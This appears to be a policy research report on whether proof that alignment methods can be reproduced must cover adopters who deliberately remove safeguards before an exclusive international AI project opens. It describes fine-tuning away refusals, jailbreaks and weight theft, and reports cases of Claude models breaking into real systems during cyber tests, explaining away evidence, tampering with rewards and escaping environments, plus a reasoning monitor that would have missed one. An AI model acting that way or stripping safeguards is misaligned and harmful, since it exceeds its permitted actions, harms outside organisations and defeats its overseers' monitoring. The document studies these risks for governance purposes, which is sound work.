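# Whether proof that AI alignment can be reproduced must cover adopters who deliberately weaken safeguards

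## The exclusive project, the condition for ending it, and the kinds of adopter

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. No one yet knows how to do this reliably for systems much more capable than people. Some researchers have therefore proposed moving the most advanced AI from competing companies to one international project and legally banning everyone else from developing it. If the monopoly is justified because alignment is unsolved, solving alignment seems to be a reason to end it. One way to check a solution is to see whether teams outside the project get the same results using the project's methods.

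Some of those outside teams will apply the methods in full but lack skill, some will skip steps to save money, and others will deliberately remove the protections. The dispute is over whether the proof must hold for this last group too. Governments may learn little from a proof that covers only careful users, because it may not show them what will happen once the monopoly ends. But if the proof has to withstand deliberate sabotage, it may never be achieved, and the temporary monopoly would then become permanent. Few authors have addressed this question directly, so most of the relevant arguments come from other debates and need some care when applied here.

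In this report, exclusivity means that one international project has the sole legal right to develop AI above an agreed level. Opening is the end of exclusivity, after which others may also develop such AI. An adopter is any state, company or group that would then build or modify such systems. A reproducibility standard is a rule that allows opening only after independent teams have obtained the project's alignment results using its published methods.

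### One developer and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the plainest proposal for an exclusive project. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of computing power (the paper suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations), have cloud providers block such runs, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stay out. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

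The consortium's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. Only if they succeeded would they move slowly to more capable systems. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), states the condition as "compelling affirmative evidence" that the consortium can develop powerful systems safely. This is a heavy burden of proof, but it governs what the consortium itself may do next.

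Hausenloy and colleagues also want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries, because a safety method can also help others build more capable systems. For example, while trying to rely less on opaque models, the consortium might learn to get the same capability out of a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied that technique to the largest existing models would get a much more powerful system without the safety the consortium intended.

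This makes a reproducibility standard hard to meet. Outside teams cannot reproduce a method that the vetting process holds back, and the moratorium would make it a crime for them to train a system at the relevant level. They would also struggle to hire people who know how the work is done in practice, because the consortium's scientists would sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements. Two features of the proposal could help. One is a "compute bank" through which outsiders might use the consortium's computing power remotely, and the other is a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest neither for replication, but either could give a second team a lawful place to attempt it.

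The dispute is over the condition for ending exclusivity, and the paper doesn't set one. It covers how the consortium starts, how it guards its secrets and how members share the profits from systems they deploy, but not when anyone else may develop advanced AI again. The omission is more understandable given that the paper is short and expressly leaves legislation and political feasibility aside.

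The monopoly could loosen without anybody deciding to end it. In Miotti's proposal, the consortium sets and updates the threshold above which only it may build. Between that threshold and a lower one, companies may build if they can show regulators affirmative evidence of safety. Raising the upper threshold therefore opens some formerly exclusive work to outsiders. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves threshold updates to an international organisation that the parties would still have to negotiate. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later centralised design, also has adjustable capability limits for everyone outside a few secure facilities. In such schemes, the question of which adopters a proof must cover could come up in a technical revision, which would get much less attention than a treaty amendment.

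Miotti has since emphasized prohibition, calling on governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning.

### How other proposals would end the restrictions

The most explicit list of end conditions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would bind everyone, with no exemption for a privileged project, so the paper does not itself apply its end conditions to a monopoly.

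Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution.

They add that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and other problems, and they call the details open to debate. The draft articles on duration and revision don't include any of this as a test. The agreement Scher and colleagues wrote has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could refuse to lift the restrictions, whatever the evidence.

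The list puts the monitored international project at the end of the halt, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues begin with it. The list thus describes how the world might get from no builders to one, but not from one to many. It also lists misuse controls separately from the items on alignment. This fits best with the view that alignment research has to show that the methods work, while other measures deal with people who would undo them. But the list has the controls in place before restrictions lift, so it does not support lifting restrictions on the basis of alignment results alone.

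*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill. It proposes a coalition led by the United States, with a monopoly on frontier training and a design that draws heavily on the satellite consortium Intelsat. MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly for breathing space, since even being able to pause for a few months at a crucial point could be very valuable. The treaty is an interim arrangement with a deadline, rather than a test, for its replacement. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

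Such a deadline prevents the monopoly from continuing by default, but it does not ensure that the project opens up. The definitive arrangements could renew exclusivity or end it, and the date arrives whether or not any replication has succeeded. MacAskill's draft also allows a finished model to be released to outsiders without a replication test. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) is a "major decision" that takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could not force a release alone, but a large enough coalition could. The treaty's definitions of "safe" and "secure" models would bear on the choice. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

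The broadest public text on the subject is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both firm public support and a broad consensus among scientists "that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that a group of scientists and public figures made the call in October 2025.

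The phrase "will be done" does not specify who will do it. If only one supervised project will, the scientists need to agree only about that project, but if the prohibition lifts for everyone, they need to agree about everyone. The phrase also predicts how people will act, so a method that works when people use it would not be enough if many people were going to remove it. It would be unfair to read a petition as strictly as a statute, and the signatories surely disagree about this. But read literally, the statement leans towards a wide range of adopters, more so than the MIRI list does.

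Other plans have no such condition. *A Narrow Path* has three phases: twenty years without superintelligence, then stable international institutions, then work on transformative AI under human control. Its executive summary contains no test that must be met before others may build. Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reject exclusivity altogether. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up.

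OpenAI also wants many companies in the field. In a post that Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November 2026, the company proposes that developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the shared standards should also minimise opportunities for misuse by third parties. The proposal sets a condition on each company's next step in a field already open to many companies. It is relevant here mainly because it includes third parties in the standard, whereas the MIRI list has a separate item for them.

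### What an outside team would reproduce

Developers train current AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts numbers called weights until the system does well on its training material. Scher and colleagues say a modern system has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and stress that no one can set them by hand to give the system a particular goal. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and change it.

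Training comes in stages. The longest, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities from huge amounts of data. Developers then train it further to shape its conduct. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests, accept correction, and tell the truth about what it is doing. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. It can add safety or remove it, since either way it changes the same numbers, the model's parameters. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes fine-tuning in its definition of a training run, partly because fine-tuning also changes these parameters.

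A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers can train it into the model, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests, or place it around the model, such as a separate program that reads the model's output and blocks some of it. Someone who holds the weights can avoid the second kind by running the model without that program.

Reproducibility in science means that an independent team gets the same result by the same method. For alignment, let M be the published method, A a set of teams, and T a set of tests that an aligned system should pass. The standard requires that for every team *a* in A, the system M(*a*) that the team builds passes T. Most of the argument about honest and less honest adopters seems to be about who belongs in A.

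Removers do not fit that formula. They run the method, or obtain a system someone else made with it, and then do something further, R, to undo the result. To cover them, the standard has to require that R(M(*a*)) still passes T, or at least that any R that makes it fail takes more than an agreed amount of effort. A model's tamper resistance is the least effort that someone who holds its weights needs to remove a safeguard. Including removers therefore changes what the test measures as well as whom it samples. An ordinary replication would never measure tamper resistance, because a team that volunteers to reproduce a result is trying to make the method work.

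### Three kinds of adopter

An honest adopter tries to apply the alignment method fully but may lack skill, staff or computing power. For example, a public laboratory in a mid-sized country, with forty researchers and rented chips, might follow the published method and still get one step wrong because the project's own staff did that step by habit and never wrote down how. The secrecy rules in the consortium proposal would make such failures more likely.

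The cost-cutting adopter omits or shortens safety work to save money or time, without wanting a harmful system. A company might run the prescribed safety training but skip the last month of testing because a rival is about to launch. Its motive is to avoid the alignment cost, meaning whatever a developer gives up in money, time or performance by applying the method. Hausenloy and colleagues use the common name "safety tax" and expect unsafe systems to win under competition, since more computing power and a direct connection to the Internet make a system more attractive to buyers. Forethought likewise worries that countries outside the coalition might cut corners to stay competitive, and MacAskill proposes giving them a share of the benefits.

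A remover is anyone who deliberately takes safeguards out of a system, whatever their motive. Suppose a computer security firm has the weights of a model that refuses to write attack code. The firm fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples in which the model complies, then uses the result to test its clients' defences. The firm is a remover even though it means no harm. A group that wanted a biological weapon could follow the same steps with different examples, and it would be a remover too.

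The categories overlap somewhat. Cost-cutters are defined by their motive and removers by what they do, so a company that switches off an expensive monitoring program to save on electricity fits both. The working rule is that leaving safety work undone counts as cost-cutting, and taking out an existing safeguard counts as removal.

Removing safeguards is also distinct from misuse. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. It does not always require removing safeguards, because people can also jailbreak a model, tricking it with carefully worded requests while leaving its weights unchanged. Loss of control is harm from a system that pursues ends its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop. A remover can cause loss of control without intending any harm, if the removed safeguard was what kept the system obedient. Anyone who would exclude removers from an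 alignment standard because they are a misuse problem has to address this case.

### A method, a model, or the rules around them

A certificate for a method means that anyone who follows specified steps with specified resources should end up with an aligned system. A reproducibility standard most naturally certifies this, and the first two items on the MIRI list, the record of solved problems and the consensus on methods, are evidence of this type. Such a certificate gives no information about people who do not follow the steps.

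A finished model is different because examiners have a particular set of weights that they can attack and fine-tune, measuring how soon its safeguards fail. Miotti's affirmative evidence is of this type, because developers would have to show that the risk from each dangerous system is acceptably low. One of his illustrative criteria is evidence that jailbreaking the model costs more than a certain sum, such as $100,000. He concedes that experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety, but this criterion does account for a hostile user, which replication by friendly teams does not. However, a certificate for one model does not cover the next model that someone trains or a modified copy of the same one.

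Rules can apply to people who never use the method or the certified model. They include licences, inspections, chip tracking, security requirements for weights and penalties for removing safeguards, as well as the misuse and proliferation controls on the MIRI list. Governments could certify that such rules exist and work, much as they could certify a method. Whether the rules can be made to work against someone determined to remove safeguards is a hard empirical question. Much of the disagreement about adopters becomes a disagreement about this question, because someone who thinks the rules will work can require less of the method and the model.

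### Four ways a safeguard can be missing

Suppose that some years after the project opens, an advanced system turns out to lack a safeguard that the published method would have given it. This could have happened in four ways, which call for different proof.

The developer may never have applied the method, perhaps because it had its own approach or thought the danger exaggerated. No amount of successful replication elsewhere would address this case. A rule making the method compulsory would, and so would making the method so cheap and useful that every developer wants to use it.

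Alternatively, the developer may have applied only part of the method. An honest team may have failed at a difficult step, or a cost-cutting team may have left it out, and the two systems could look the same from outside. A standard could address both cases by having teams of modest skill reproduce the results, with some of them running shortened versions of the method to see how quickly the safety disappears.

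In the third case, the developer applied everything and the replication succeeded completely, but it made no difference because the adopter later removed the safeguard.

Finally, a third party may have obtained the weights and removed the safeguard. This case is a problem for anyone who would test only honest adopters, because the original adopter was honest, competent and thorough, but someone else stole, leaked or was given a copy. Both proposals for an exclusive project try to guard against this while the project lasts. Hausenloy and colleagues want isolated hardware, background checks and one of the most secure facilities on Earth, because even a system with safety measures is dangerous in malicious hands. MacAskill's scheme would encrypt the weights and split them among the founding members, if technically feasible, so that no one could use them unless two-thirds of the members agreed.

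Opening increases the number of places that need such protection. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the computing researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. Suppose there are 30 adopters, each with an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one loses its weights in a given year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single project with the same security. This is not a forecast, because the 2 per cent is invented and the estimate of 30 dates from 2023. But it does show that removers can still obtain weights to work on when every adopter is honest, and that a standard creates more copies to steal as it admits more honest adopters.

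## The case for testing honest adopters only

The view that a replication trial needs to cover only honest adopters has four premises, which different authors have mostly defended for other purposes:

- A replication shows whether other teams can obtain a result when they try to.
- No method can bind someone who declines to use it, or who undoes its result afterwards.
- Misuse is a separate problem with its own remedies, so governments can make it a separate condition for opening.
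- Those remedies will hold back the people whom the trial leaves out.

Anyone who accepts all four claims can say that a trial with honest teams answers the only question a trial of an alignment method can answer. The claims about replication and refusal are hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the claims about remedies, for which there is less evidence.

### What a replication can show

Suppose the international project publishes a method for training models that accept correction, and seven laboratories use it successfully. One of them then fine-tunes its model on examples of a model resisting correction, and its model starts to resist. That laboratory has learned something about how much fine-tuning the model can withstand, but it has not found evidence that the method fails, because the method had already produced a model that accepted correction.

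No replication can cover a developer that never uses the method. Tamper resistance would not help either, since it works only against people who start from a model that someone else aligned.

Governments can conclude from this that someone's success in removing safeguards does not count against the alignment method. It doesn't follow that a working method is reason enough to end exclusivity, because the conditions for ending it are a policy choice. Someone could accept the whole argument about replication and still want tamper resistance as a separate condition.

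Aviation has a similar division of labour. Regulators certify an airliner on the assumption that trained pilots will fly it, and they leave hijackers mostly to airport screening. But the scope of certification can change when measures outside the aircraft fail. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators also required stronger cockpit doors, which made the aircraft itself part of the defence against hijackers.

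### Accidents, casual misuse and funded attackers

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023) stated the distinction between honest users and determined attackers most clearly in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay about chatbots that sorts the harms from language models by who causes them. They wrote about alignment as companies then practised it, not about an international project. The main technique was reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

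They judged that the technique had largely worked for ordinary users who mean no harm. Earlier models would answer innocent prompts with offensive stereotypes, whereas a ChatGPT user had to trick the model to get anything similar. Casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages, use finished products and rarely have the time or skill to modify a model. The company offering the product can therefore add other defences, such as scanning requests for known jailbreaks, so alignment only has to make the harm somewhat harder to cause.

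Narayanan and colleagues called model alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune the alignment out of an open model, and recent research suggested that this worked on closed models too. On their view, it doesn't matter that such adversaries defeat alignment, because it was never a viable defence against them. They wanted defences where attacks arrive, such as social media platforms and software code.

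Applied to the international project, the argument would be that a trial with skilled removers tests alignment on a task it was never suited for. Part of this argument does not carry over well. Narayanan and colleagues thought that unaligned models would exist whatever regulators did, partly because scammers and propagandists can make do with open models that companies have already released. An exclusive project concerns harms that need more capable systems, which nobody outside the project should have until it opens. Opening would itself supply removers with the models they need. A group that could not afford to train such a model would have to obtain someone else's, and for that group tamper resistance could matter a great deal.

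Their conclusion is also awkward for anyone who wants alignment results to trigger opening, because Narayanan and colleagues advised against relying on model alignment for catastrophic risks without fundamental breakthroughs. They doubted that a narrowly technical approach would be enough even against serious accidents involving autonomous agents, the kind of failure an honest adopter would have. A supporter of testing honest adopters only can answer that the project's method would be such a breakthrough, since otherwise there would be nothing to replicate. That seems fair, but a breakthrough might also make alignment harder to remove, so the supporter can't assume that the essay's pessimism about funded attackers would still apply.

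Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the distinction in their later work. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they described misuse that breaks no safeguard. A phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious web page, is usually an ordinary email, and the model that writes it never sees the page, so a developer could prevent such emails only by stopping the model from writing emails altogether. If they are right, much misuse would remain possible even with perfect tamper resistance, and governments need defences outside the model whichever adopters the trial covers. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejected the blanket statement, arguing that some safety measures do belong in the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again analysed accidents, misuse and misalignment as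 separate risks.

By September 2026, AI agents at two leading companies had attacked real computer systems during tests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, still held that neither alignment nor security measures around an agent help against malicious users. But they conceded that they had been too confident that legitimate companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

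### Misuse as a condition of its own

The usual definition of alignment gives another reason to keep misuse out of the trial. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. A developer who wants help with an attack and trains a model that provides it therefore has an aligned model. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. They also describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating named leaders of the field.

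If a malicious team followed the project's method faithfully but substituted its own aims, its work might therefore count as a successful replication. To exclude that team, the examiners would have to judge whether the developer's aims are acceptable, which is a different question from whether the system does what the developer wants.

For bad principals, Guest and colleagues recommend measures that do not change the alignment method. Governments could deny malicious actors access to large computing clusters, limit the release of the most powerful models so that such actors cannot remove the models' safeguards, and punish misuse. MIRI also lists misuse controls as a separate end condition. Guest and colleagues worry that alignment work can create a false sense of security, and that seems a real danger here. If twenty laboratories had reproduced the project's results, governments might neglect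 misuse controls, which the trial never tested.

A separate misuse condition may also be less separate than it sounds. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that "capability control" should be a distinct goal from alignment. They mean hard limits on what a model may do, even when someone is deliberately trying to elicit the forbidden behaviour. They would set these limits through the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system. Only the guardrails are outside the model, so a government that adopted this version of the misuse condition would still need attackers to test finished models. The project would then have to do much of the work that testing only honest adopters seemed to avoid.

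### Failures by a team that was trying

The experience of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, suggests that a trial with honest teams would be harder than critics might expect. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet.

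The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's instructions said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, took credentials, and gained access to a database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. A third, internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

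Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed either. According to Anthropic, checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both precautions are ordinary, and a weaker team could easily omit both.

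Anthropic's first diagnosis was also partly wrong. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew that strong claim about the models' beliefs and identified two kinds of misalignment: the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Researchers reached this view by rerunning the models from various points in the records with altered evidence and examining their internal activity. Mythos 5 still attacked when they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

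The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An honest team with less time and fewer specialists might well have fixed the internet connection, ended the investigation and kept using the model.

This is mostly Anthropic's own account, and the evaluation organisation METR had not yet carried out its independent investigation. The incidents also happened while Anthropic was testing its models, not while a second team was reproducing an alignment method, so we can't use them to estimate how often a replication would fail. But they show that a developer acting in good faith, with considerable expertise, can still fail to notice a dangerous model.

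### What a less capable team might lack

An adopter may be "less capable" in one respect and strong in another. The most obvious respect is staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026, before it knew of the incidents. A laboratory with forty researchers could not reassign that many people. Even at Anthropic, people had to judge each training task that the automated checks flagged, and they sometimes dismissed real defects as false alarms.

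Computing power matters for correcting mistakes as well as for training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. A team that had rented its chips for a fixed period might not be able to repeat those three days.

An honest team may be most likely to make unnoticed mistakes in its training data. Much of the later training consists of practice tasks that a program scores, and a badly made task can reward cheating. During a freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks and settings in its own production mix for cheating, broken tasks or faulty configuration. The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 settings in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack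 other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. Before that training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. A team could therefore follow the published steps exactly and still get a different result because it supplied its own practice tasks.

If an honest team reproduces alignment but has weak security, people who want to remove the safeguards could steal its models. Anthropic's security measures included cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. A replication trial would not normally measure a team's security.

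Honest adopters may also lack the ability to notice failure. The breaches in Anthropic's July review came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a team that ran and reviewed 5,000 tests would have about a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so a small team might see several or none, depending on which exercises it chose. More testing would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic reports that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

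Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, and a team that cannot detect this may sincerely report success. To be very informative, the trial would have to include some honest teams that are weak in each of these respects. If the project instead chose well-funded laboratories staffed by its own former scientists, it would learn little about most honest adopters.

### Who gets in after opening

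A trial of honest teams, however demanding or successful, samples only some of the adopters who would gain access if the model were opened. If twenty honest teams succeed, governments have some reason to expect the next honest team to succeed, but they have learned nothing about a buyer who plans to strip the model's safeguards.

Governments could lift exclusivity only for adopters who resemble the teams in the trial, and check their security and staffing before they build anything. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing regimes in which regulators could block a deployment that poses more risk than society will accept. Their proposal is aimed at reckless developers rather than malicious ones, but a rule on who may adopt could exclude both.

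Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are a small example of controlled admission. The company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the tests run without internet access. The tester checks the isolation before every evaluation, confirms that the task has a solution, and monitors the model in real time. Anthropic resumed external cyber tests only once these practices were in place. It can insist on them because it owns the models and can refuse to supply them. After opening, however, a state with its own chips and the published method would not need anyone else's model, so a licensing body would have to control computing power or rely on the threat of sanctions.

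Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, doubt that this sort of control can last. Their *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) argues that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are costly and brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that nuclear controls could rely on, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the controls. They would rather invest in society's ability to withstand attacks. They had in mind today's market, where rivals can match the best models within months. A world that had enforced a monopoly would already be tracking chips and policing large training runs, which gives admission control a better start than they assume. It is less clear how long that advantage would last once the method was public and dozens of organisations had people who knew how to use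 it.

The reply also depends on the treaty having a separate condition for adopters who remove safeguards. If the treaty required both a successful replication by honest teams and working controls on everyone else, the risk of removal could still delay opening the field, because governments would have to show that something stops the removers. The remaining dispute would be whether that protection has to be in the model or may be outside it. If the treaty required only the replication test, the same trial would open the field with nothing in place against removers.

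Licensing only honest adopters would not keep out everyone who removes safeguards. During the capture-the-flag exercises, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, but the company had deliberately turned off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released products so that it could measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Since motive does not matter, Anthropic counts as having removed safeguards even though it was an honest developer doing routine safety work. A misuse condition would not catch such cases, because nobody intended harm. A trial of honest teams would therefore have to check whether they can switch safeguards off for testing and still contain the system.

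## The case for covering adopters who remove safeguards

After opening, dozens of adopters could switch safeguards off as Anthropic did for its tests, and some might have worse motives. People who want the proof to cover these adopters argue that a single removal could be enough for a catastrophe, however well everyone else behaved, so their case doesn't depend on many adopters doing it.

### One removal may be enough

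The arithmetic is the same as for stolen weights. If N adopters decide independently, and each has a chance p of removing an important safeguard within some period, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 50 adopters and a 2 per cent chance of failure each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. To keep the total below 5 per cent, each adopter's chance would have to be about 0.1 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why reliability that seems excellent in one adopter may be poor across fifty. If 0.1 per cent is each adopter's chance per year, the total reaches about 39 per cent after ten years.

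Adopters would not decide independently, because they would read the same research, face the same rivals and perhaps copy one another. For a given p, this correlation makes it less likely that anyone removes a safeguard. If all fifty always did the same thing, the chance of a removal would be only 2 per cent, but any removal would involve all fifty. Differences between adopters make a removal more likely. If forty-nine adopters would never remove a safeguard and one certainly would, the average chance would still be 2 per cent, but a removal would be certain. Governments should therefore worry more about the least reliable adopter they admit than about the average one.

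The formula also gives the chance of at least one removal, not of a catastrophe. If each removal leads to catastrophe with probability q, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. With the same 50 adopters and a q of 1 per cent, that chance is about 1 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for at least one removal. A security firm that strips a model's refusals to test its clients' defences would probably have a very low q. Treating 64 per cent as the risk of catastrophe assumes that q is close to 1, which needs a separate argument.

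### How many people would want a catastrophe

The best-known argument that one person could be enough to cause a disaster comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never have used one. But any large population includes a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Some technologies might be so destructive and easy to use that these few would almost certainly cause a disaster, unless policing or global governance were far better than now.

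Bostrom argues that this depends on how much damage one incident does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. For AI, the higher the capability level at which governments open the field, the stronger the case for covering adopters who remove safeguards. A model that helps with fraud is like the small bomb, while one that can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen is more like Bostrom's second case.

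Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people helps less than one might expect. If one person can cause the disaster, cutting the number who want to from a thousand to five hundred makes no difference. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so he spreads his guess evenly over several orders of magnitude and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Vetting that kept out half of all malicious adopters could likewise reduce the risk only slightly.

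This argument is weaker when there are few adopters. Bostrom writes that a handful of actors with a terrible capability would not be so alarming if only one in a million would choose to use it, and fifty licensed states and companies may well include none that wants to destroy civilisation. But many more individuals can access the weights, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. If each of the fifty adopters gave 2,000 employees access, then at a rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one of these 100,000 people belonged to this group would be roughly 10 per cent. If an adopter published its weights and ten million people had the skill to modify them, we should expect about ten such people.

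Part of his paper therefore supports controlled admission. While a dangerous technology still needs specialised equipment, screening the staff of the few laboratories that have it could reduce the risk for some years. He also suggests that a few closely monitored firms could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else has to own a synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be remote access to a model whose weights stay with the project.

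Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. His general remedy is surveillance and governance, and he does not discuss what an alignment method should have to withstand. But he does note that punishment won't deter people who accept their own destruction, even if they are certain to get caught, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

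### Removal by people who mean well

Malice is only one source of p. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the same formula applies to people who all want the common good. Each of N agents can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with an independent random error. Even if the action is harmful, the most optimistic agent will take it if they overestimate its value enough.

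Suppose fifty health ministries hold a model that refuses to discuss how pathogens spread. Each considers removing the refusal to speed up vaccine research, but removing it would do more harm than good. In Bostrom and colleagues' numerical example, where the typical error in estimating the harm is as large as the harm itself, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and over 99.9 per cent with fifty, even if all of them have been screened for bad motives.

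One of their historical examples resembles removing a safeguard. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

To reduce this risk, Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning agents defer to a shared rule or a majority vote, as American microbiologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research from mid-1974 until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. An opening treaty could similarly forbid adopters from removing a safeguard unless most of the others agreed. Agents can also correct for the problem individually. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to the paper, stresses that people who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. Bostrom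 and colleagues had already calculated how much more cautious ideally rational agents should be, but doubted that real people could manage it. None of these remedies would stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

They also concede that the world might well have been worse off if everyone had deferred to the group in the past, since much progress came from dissidents. Their argument applies equally to anyone who can block a good action alone. Under the MIRI draft, for example, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place because it was too pessimistic. The curse therefore gives governments reason to fear the most reckless adopter who removes safeguards, but also to avoid letting the most cautious party decide when opening happens.

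### A definition of safety that includes removers

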